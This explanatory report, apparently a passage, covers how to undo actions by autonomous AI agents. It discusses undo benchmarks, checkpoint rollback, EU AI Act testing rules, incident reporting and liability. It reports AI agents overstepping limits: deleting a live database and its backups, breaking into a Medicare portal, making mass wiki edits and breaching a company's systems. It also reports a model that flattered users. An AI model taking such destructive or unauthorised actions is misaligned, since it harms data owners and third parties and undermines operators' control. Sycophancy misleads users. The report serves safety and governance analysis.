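Steps 1 and 2 succeed, but at step 3 the pump doesn't start. Step 4 never runs, so there is no crew to cancel. The agent reopens the old main and then closes the link valve. If it closed the link first, the homes would have no water until the main was open again. In general, if *Cᵢ* compensates for step *i*, a failure at step *j* calls for

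*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software engineers, recommends compensating steps that are safe to repeat, because the compensation may fail partway. "Open the valve fully" is safe to repeat, but repeating "open the valve another 20 percent" would open it too far. The agent also has to keep the information the compensation needs, such as how far open the valve was originally.

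Other people can react to each step before the saga finishes. While the link valve is open, an engineer in the next district might notice the lower pressure and speed up a pump. Closing the link valve won't slow that pump down.

Some steps, such as notifying a customer, have no compensating action. The agent should send such a notice last, when no later step can fail and make it wrong. A plan with two such steps is riskier, because the second can fail after the first has taken effect.

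### When nobody knows whether a step worked

The saga rule assumes that the failed step did nothing. But the pump might have started even though its confirmation was lost. If the agent then reopened the main, it would send high-pressure water towards people's homes. At step 4, an agent that tried again after getting no reply might book two crews.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle a lost confirmation. Each simulated office task was run twice, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that couldn't recover from agents that couldn't do the task at all. Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in 46.7 percent of the tasks they had completed normally. Simple retrying duplicated an action in 53.3 percent of trials.

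More capable models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together completed 79.2 percent of normal runs, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21.5 percent of the tasks they could do. The most effective remedy was to attach a key to each request so that the receiving service could detect and ignore repeats. Recovery rose to 33.2 percent when only some services checked the keys, and to 97.2 percent when all of them did. An operator may gain more from changing the services that its agent calls than from buying a better model.

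The best response also depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues compared the two commercial models' recovery rates on four multi-part tasks.

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Retry with keys | Check the outcome, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Partway through it | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After it, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

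Half-finished changes were the hardest to repair. Checking before retrying helped with only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment where the agent could see which part had finished. In another, a lock file left by the interrupted attempt blocked Git, and the agent had no permitted way to fix that. The benchmark has only 12 tasks, all in simulated services with one fault at a time, so the percentages may not carry over to a real network. The general pattern probably does, because retrying is harmless only if the earlier attempt changed nothing.

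### SagaLLM and STRATUS

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, separate agents book flights, hotels and trains, and each booking has a matching cancellation. The software stores the inputs, outputs and reasons for every action outside the models, as well as which bookings depend on others. If a flight falls through, the software can identify which hotel and train bookings to cancel, even if the models no longer have a record of them.

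Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems. In one, a traffic accident disrupted a plan to get friends to a wedding. DeepSeek R1, working alone, sent a driver to the airport although he had already been there and left. Claude 3.7 ignored the delay. Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though their account shows that OpenAI's o1 also got everyone there on time with a less efficient plan.

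The results include no success rates, and nobody made or cancelled a real booking. They suggest that agents replan better with a reliable record of their actions, but provide little evidence on whether compensation works with real airlines and hotels.

The evidence for undoing changes is stronger in Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, who built a system that repairs faults in cloud computing services. It works as follows:

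1. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it. Neither can change anything.
2. A third agent saves the current state and tries a repair of up to 20 commands. No other agent can make changes during this time.
3. The software scores the severity of the fault before and after, from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If the severity is no higher, the change stays. If it has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, newest first, and the repair agent can try something else.

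The system rejects commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

The full system, using GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved two when limited to one attempt per problem, and three when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts. The sample is small, but the difference is large, probably because each failed repair left the next one a worse starting point. The system also solved half of 18 problems from another benchmark. In eight of the 18, however, it relied on restarting failed parts, which cleared the artificial faults but might not clear real ones.

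Chen and colleagues prove that the severity is never higher after a completed or reversed repair than before it. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, and it doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of their examples, the severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. They say an aborted attempt leaves no trace in the states that other agents see, but customers using the service during the attempt could well notice. The score can also miss damage that sets off no alert. For example, a water utility that scored repairs only by pressure would keep a repair that turned the water brown.

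*AOI* (2026), which presents a rival system, argues that STRATUS ties reasoning too closely to execution. In AOI's system, the planning agent cannot run commands, and the agent that makes changes is limited to an approved list of actions. Cloud services are also unusually well suited to this kind of undo, because their software already keeps a description of the desired state and works to restore it.

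Few researchers have worked on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a June survey of agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of what such agents store. This stored information includes the agent's memories and records of commitments it has made to outsiders. Across 435 works, the survey found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. The survey covers published research, so companies may have better tools than it suggests. But *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a November survey of AI in running online services, still lists verification and rollback among the things further progress depends on.

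### Recovery that destroys later work

Undoing an agent's mistake can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file, letting someone else edit it afterwards, and then trying three ways to remove the agent's edit.

| Recovery method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
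| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Left the file alone |

A three-way merge compares three versions of a file: the one before the agent's edit, the one just after it and the current one. This lets the software separate the agent's change from changes other people made later. If those changes overlap, the software can't determine what the result should be, so a person has to decide.

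The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table and the row with it. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared before and after would have passed. *DART* (2026) likewise concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient when later work depends on the step that failed. It also checks whether a proposed rollback is safe for that work.

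Git's documented undo, which loses information about an unfinished merge, also removes whichever commit is newest. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the undo took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. A simple check that the newest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

The researchers also typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts typed in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. When the page saved a local copy after every keystroke, all three recovered the full text. The browsers ran with different settings, which may partly explain the difference between them. An operator still needs to know how a page stores its text before assigning "close tab" a reversibility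 class.

### Reverting the AI doesn't revert the world

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which record the agent's conversation and progress so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent did outside the program, such as to a bank account or a river. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes when another service sends a faulty reply. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

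Banks often guard against duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. But a language model rarely writes exactly the same request twice, so the restored agent makes up a new reference number and the bank treats the transfer as a new payment. In a test with simulated services, the agent repeated the action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen only once.

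Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a separate model compares each new request with that record. If the request means the same thing as an earlier one, the agent gets the earlier reply and the action isn't repeated. If the recipient or amount is different, the software blocks the request until someone confirms that it is a new action. They haven't tested this remedy, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since checked how five frameworks behave when they resume, and offers a fix for the part that saves checkpoints.

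A simpler precaution is to have ordinary software create the reference number. *UndoBench* derives the number from the task and the details of the request, so identical requests get the same number. That works only if the restored agent repeats the details exactly, and it would also merge two identical payments when both were intended. For bookings and payments, the utility could issue a numbered order for each one and let the agent use each number only once.

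If engineers restore the water agent to a point just after someone approved a river discharge, the agent will have the approval but no record of having used it, so it could use it again. The approval gate should therefore keep its own list of used approvals.

Replacing the model has similar limits. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The withdrawal changed later replies but not past conversations, and it couldn't undo any decisions people had already made because of the model's praise. If the utility goes back to an earlier model, it will still have to review what the newer one did. That is much easier if the log records which version took each action.

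### PocketOS and Knight Capital

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database that customers of the software company PocketOS depended on, along with its backups. This took about nine seconds, too fast for a person to intervene, so only a limit on the agent or a copy it couldn't reach could have protected the data.

PocketOS later recovered data, but an operator shouldn't count on that, because an unrehearsed recovery may take days or fail. A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's account can't delete it. The water utility should keep at least one copy of its settings and logs under a separate account, preferably with a different provider.

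Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily in under an hour in 2012, made its losses worse by removing new code from servers where it was working. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight had installed the code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. Incoming orders carried a marker that the new code handled correctly, but on the eighth server the marker started an old, unused function that kept sending orders long after it should have stopped. When Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, the marker started the old function on those servers too.

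While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran the old code while orders with the marker were still arriving, so the fault spread to them. Knight lost more than $460 million. Going back to the old software couldn't cancel the trades either, and the firm had to close billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

The reversal was partial because Knight restored the old code while the new kind of order was still coming in. A water utility could make the same mistake if its new valve software read "20" as 20 percent closed and its old software read it as 20 percent open. If engineers reinstalled the old software while the agent's commands were still in the queue, valves meant to be 80 percent open would be set to 20 percent open. The engineers should first block new commands and clear the queue, then restore all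 the parts that depend on each other together. If they can't tell which parts those are, it is safer to hold the equipment in a safe state than to guess.

### A recovery test before launch

*Can You Undo It?* concludes that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act without asking. The operator also needs the basic conditions for restoration, a tested recovery route, and protection for later work. The utility can test most of this in a simulator and then in one district at a quiet time.

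1. **Choose the actions.** Test every type of action that the agent may take without approval, including unusual combinations of options. Then test the compensating action for each type in R2.
2. **Record the starting state.** Use separate instruments as well as the agent's log. For a valve, measure flow, pressure and water clarity as well as position.
3. **Act, then recover.** Use only the staff and accounts that would be available at three in the morning. Compare the result with the starting state.
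4. **Add later work.** Repeat the test after an engineer has changed a different setting, and again after an engineer has changed the same one. The recovery passes if it keeps the engineer's change or stops to ask.
5. **Interrupt the action.** Cut the connection before the change, partway through it, and after it but before the confirmation. The action should end up complete or fully reversed, and should never happen twice.
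6. **Interrupt the recovery.** Stop it halfway and run it again. The result should be the same as if it had run once.
7. **Restore the agent.** Return it to a checkpoint from before a test booking and let it continue. It should not make a second booking, and the gate should refuse an approval that it has already used.
8. **Lose the main system.** On a test copy, confirm that the agent's account can't delete the separate backup. Then rebuild everything from that backup alone.

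If an action fails the test, the utility should require approval for it until engineers have fixed the recovery route and repeated the test. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent's tools or the software they control. Testing a few valves doesn't prove that all of them work, so engineers should include the oldest, which are most likely to stick.

The utility should set a time limit for each recovery in advance. If rebuilding the controls from the backup takes eight hours and the east side has only six hours of stored water, the test has failed, even if every setting comes back correctly.

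## Law, reporting and liability

A recovery test shows the water utility what it can repair, but not whether the trial is legal, whom to inform if something goes wrong, or who pays for irreparable damage. In the European Union, for example, the AI Act has specific rules for testing AI systems in real conditions.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows. A utility can therefore simulate its network without the Act applying, but a trial in one district may fall under it.

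That depends on whether the agent is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the supply of water as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system used only to optimise performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The water agent is meant to save water and energy, but a bad setting could leave firefighters without water, so it is probably high-risk, whereas an agent that only measures wells on a plastic plate is probably not high-risk.

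Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems before they go into service, and these conditions matter most for the water trial.

| Condition | Effect on the water trial |
|---|---|
| A national market surveillance authority approves the testing plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out | The plan has to state the districts, dates, methods and monitoring |
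| The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months | The live stages up to eight districts take about 350 days and barely fit. The final year doesn't |
| The people taking part give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without a reason | The utility may need the consent of every household in a district |
| Qualified people with enough training and authority oversee the test | The night shift needs an engineer who can stop the agent |
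| The system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded" | The 190 setting changes should pass, but a discharge that the agent makes alone would not |
| After a serious incident, the provider reports it and limits the harm at once, or suspends or ends the test | The old pumping schedule has to be ready |

The "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. That could be the utility or its supplier. If they run the test together, Article 60 requires them to agree on who does what.

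The reversal condition is hard to apply literally. An engineer can disregard a proposal before it takes effect and can reverse some decisions afterwards, but can rarely do both to the same output. The sensible reading is that people must be able to ignore the system's advice and undo what it has done. On that reading, the utility's approval gate has a legal use, because a proposed river discharge is only a recommendation until an engineer accepts it. But if engineers accept nearly every proposal within seconds, a court might doubt that they really made the decision.

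The Act doesn't define "effectively reversed" either. The condition refers only to the system's decisions, not to their consequences, so an operator could argue that closing the outlet reverses a decision to open it, even though the water has already flowed out.

The Act's consent rules are just as hard to apply. Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires that people receive clear information about the test's nature, aims and any inconvenience before they consent. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and it isn't clear whether householders participate just by using their water. If they do, one refusal could end the trial in a whole street, because the utility can't give one house a different pressure from its neighbours. If they don't, Article 60 gives them no right to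 refuse. Article 60 also has no equivalent of the council vote that van de Poel's framework would use for shared risks. A person who withdraws can have their personal data deleted, but withdrawal doesn't affect what the test has already done.

In July the EU also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up their own testing schemes for AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. Those schemes must include Article 60's rules on consent, duration and oversight, but need not include its condition on reversal, possibly because a collision can't be reversed. The EU therefore requires reversibility for a test on a water network but not for a test of an industrial robot, where the harm may be just as permanent.

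### Which provisions apply in December 2026

Article 60 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Enforcement is less certain. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that enforcement can begin in practice once member states have set up their market surveillance authorities. A utility in a country without such an authority has nowhere to submit its testing plan, and it would be strange to treat the lack of a reply as approval.

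Article 14, on human oversight, doesn't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article will require high-risk systems to let people override or reverse their output and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. It will also require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

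A water agent that starts operating before December 2027 may not have to comply with Article 14 until later. The high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which wasn't postponed, gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so until they apply, it isn't clear how much Article 73 requires outside a formal test.

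If a trial cuts off half the town for a day and the utility then restores the supply, the disruption may not count as "irreversible", in which case it need not be reported unless it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment. The utility might also need more than two days to find out whether the damage is permanent, so it would do better to report first and correct the report later, which Article 73 allows.

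Because of the postponement, a utility that puts its agent into service without a formal test seems to have fewer duties under the Act until December 2027 than one that tests it formally. Other law still applies, including the rules on drinking water and discharges, but an operator who wanted to avoid Article 60 could have a reason to skip the test.

### Rules and guidance elsewhere

Binding American rules on AI incidents come mainly from the states and cover the developers of the most advanced models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its limits. Federal agencies have instead issued guidance. The main document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, the US standards institute, wrote with two security agencies. "Super intelligence"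 is the government's term for highly capable AI.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same incidents, within 72 hours | Binding from the start of 2027 |
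| White House accord with six AI companies | Four layers of controls, and audits | A commitment by the companies |
| NIST's key practices | Least access, rapid means of stopping agents, drills, and stronger containment before a restart | Voluntary guidance |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Limits on agents' powers, and human approval at significant points | Voluntary guidance |

None of these requires a water utility to be able to undo what its agent does. Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, comes closest to what an operator needs. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, groups the framework's advice under four headings: limiting risks beforehand, making humans accountable, technical controls, and responsible use by the people who work with agents. The law firm CMS describes the framework as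 a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

Britain and China both have binding data-protection rules that let people challenge significant decisions made about them solely by automated systems. Those rules would help someone who was refused a loan by an AI, but not someone whose street lost water pressure because of one. Operators in both countries also have to check the rules for their own industry.

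The NIST guidance defines a "control incident" as significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's controls or limits. The definition includes unauthorised use of physical equipment, so it would cover a water agent that opened a forbidden valve, but not one that burst a main by making a permitted pressure change. An autonomous experimenter may do much of its damage while staying within its limits, so an operator needs a broader definition for its own records.

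### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Days after the breach | Event |
|---|---|
| 54 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
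| 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 84 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 88 | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| 92 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been informed |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. The agent had read internal files and left a small test file on the server. The direct harm seems to have been minor, but for 83 days OpenAI did not warn the agency about a weakness that somebody else might have used. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only the agency could repair the portal and check its records for other intruders.

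OpenAI had a record of the breach for 29 of those days. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. OpenAI later apologised and, as Fischer and Presta report, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The agency also lost time because the email arrived at night in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

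In another case, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki about coding. A wiki's owners can usually restore earlier versions of its pages easily, but they have to know which edits to remove. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had considered the episode similar to ones it had already disclosed. OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the wider field had "a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

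A report made by the legal deadline may also come too late for the people who can limit the damage. Suppose the water agent's discharge contains too much chlorine, and another town draws drinking water 9 km downstream. If the river flows at half a metre a second, the discharge reaches that town in five hours. A phone call within the first hour gives the town time to close its intake, but a report to a regulator 15 days later can only help explain what happened. For each hard-to-reverse action, the utility should therefore list in advance who could be affected and how to reach them at night.

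### The standards that followed

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe it in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case for review. OpenAI publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally include those involving third parties, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

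The slowest track therefore includes the cases in which outsiders may have something to repair. Publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it could invite attacks, but telling the owner privately doesn't carry the same risk. The framework lets OpenAI issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. A better rule would require the company to notify the owner privately as soon as it knows whom to contact.

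The government's standard for reporting incidents is also incomplete. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department website. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and days later appointed an official to design the disclosure process.

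NIST published its practices the next day. They include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report problems. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is strong mainly because the practices are voluntary, so victims can't make anyone follow them.

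Mandatory reporting also has gaps. In July, OpenAI's test agents breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. Californian officials said the breach didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general models. The office found the report inadequate and opened an investigation, although Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether the law required a report. The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation of such incidents, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

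Most of these rules would not cover a utility that built its agent on someone else's model. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that covers more than the leading developers, partly because people now run capable agents on openly available models. The case seems strong for water networks, where a report of one utility's near miss could alert others that use the same pumps and agent.

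### Who pays when nobody can undo the harm

Article 60 makes the provider liable for damage during a test, but leaves the details to other EU and national law. Several kinds of liability could apply to the water agent.

The most general is fault. A victim has to show that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in 1947, which treats a person as careless for omitting a precaution if

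*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a wrong notice to customers has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and costs €200,000 in illness and bottled water. The expected loss is €200 a notice. A reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of errors still prevents about €27 of it, for two minutes' work. Leaving out the review would look careless even if the reviewer wasn't very good. Courts in other countries weigh similar factors, usually without the arithmetic.

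A victim can claim under product liability without proving that anyone was careless. A revised EU directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after that date, so they would not cover an agent deployed in the summer. They also cover injury and damage to private property and private data, but not purely financial losses, so a factory that cancelled a shift because of the agent's false notice would need another legal basis for its claim.

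For the river, the EU's 2004 directive on environmental damage is more useful. It requires operators of certain activities, including many permitted discharges, to restore damaged protected species, habitats and waters to their earlier condition. If they can't restore them fully, they must compensate by providing a similar benefit, possibly at another site, and also make up for the loss in the meantime. The directive wouldn't cover every loss. If the discharge killed mussels that no law protected but left the water in good condition, perhaps nobody would have to pay.

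Insurance can ensure that there is money to pay for damage. With 730 irreversible actions a year and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the utility expects 0.73 errors a year, or €146,000 in losses. A reviewer who catches 89 percent of errors cuts the expected losses to about €16,000. An insurer therefore has a reason to charge less if the utility can prove that its approval gate works.

Shared flaws make the insurer's task harder. If one hidden flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling all 730 actions, the average loss is still €146,000 a year, but the worst year costs €146 million. An insurer that covers 50 utilities with the same agent could face claims from all of them at once. It will probably cap its payments, which leaves victims uncovered when they most need cover.

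Insurers may also improve the evidence. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, points out that insurers funded Lloyd's Register to find out which ships would sink, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. In Neely's view, markets build the safety record first and regulators codify it later. But that took decades in both cases, and insurers are concerned with harm that somebody can claim for.

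A bond pays for damage that the operator couldn't otherwise afford to repair. The operator deposits money before the trial and gets it back if there is no damage. If a utility's worst permitted discharge would cost €5 million to clean up and the utility has only €1 million, others bear the risk of the remaining €4 million unless a bond or insurance covers it. The bond should therefore match the worst result that the limits allow, not the average one. A small laboratory may be unable to deposit that much, even for a trial that is very unlikely to go wrong. If money couldn't replace what was lost, such as the last of a species, a bond can only discourage the trial.

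### Identifying which agent acted

All these claims require evidence of who caused the harm. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, and conclude that no party is clearly responsible when AI systems act by themselves. This is a real obstacle under a law that requires intent, but it doesn't rule out a negligence claim, since a company can set up a test carelessly without intending the result.

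Identifying the company responsible for an agent can be hard. The owner of a damaged website may see only the address of a rented server, and outside researchers had to infer that some of the agents active between May and July came from OpenAI. Responsibility could also be unclear if agents run by two towns' utilities both discharged into a river on the night its fish died. Each utility could blame the other, and in many legal systems the victim loses without showing that one of them more likely than not caused the harm.

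An operator can make its agents' actions easier to trace by giving each agent its own account and keeping a tamper-evident log of every command, with the time, the model version and any human approval. Outsiders also need a way to trace an action to the operator, such as a contact address on every message the agent sends. A utility that runs several agents, for example, remains answerable to its customers whichever agent made the mistake, but it can use the log to show whether the fault lay in the supplier's model, the limits the utility set or an engineer's approval.

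Good records can also expose an operator to legal claims, which gives it a reason to keep fewer records. Regulators can counter this by requiring logs, and courts can do so by drawing adverse inferences against an operator that can't produce them.

### Objections to approval and reversibility rules

Article 60 requires approval of a plan rather than of each trial, so a laboratory that tests thousands of mixtures a month would not have to wait 30 days for each one. Most laboratory research falls outside the article. Researchers can still reasonably object that approval slows useful work. For the water trial, one 30-day wait adds about 9 percent to the 350 days of live testing.

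The objection is stronger when plans change. If the supplier replaced the model four times in a year and each replacement needed a new approval, the utility could wait a total of 120 days. An authority could shorten this by approving some changes in advance, such as switching to a new model once it has passed the same simulation and a month of parallel running. It should also weigh the harm from delay, because officials are more likely to be blamed for a trial that goes wrong than for leaks that continue during the review.

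Another objection is that an operator can pass a reversibility test without showing that reversal works. Article 60 requires that decisions "can be" reversed, and an official might accept a plan that names an undo command nobody has tried. Approval by silence makes this easier, because the official may never have read the plan.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act provides for authorities to inspect real-world tests without warning, on site or remotely. To test whether recovery works, an inspector could choose restorable actions at random from the agent's log and have the engineers on duty reverse them. If a tenth of the recovery procedures didn't work, ten random checks would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and 29 checks about a 95 percent chance. Irreversible actions, such as a discharge into a river, can't be checked this way, so the authority still has to judge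 beforehand whether the reason for taking them is good enough.
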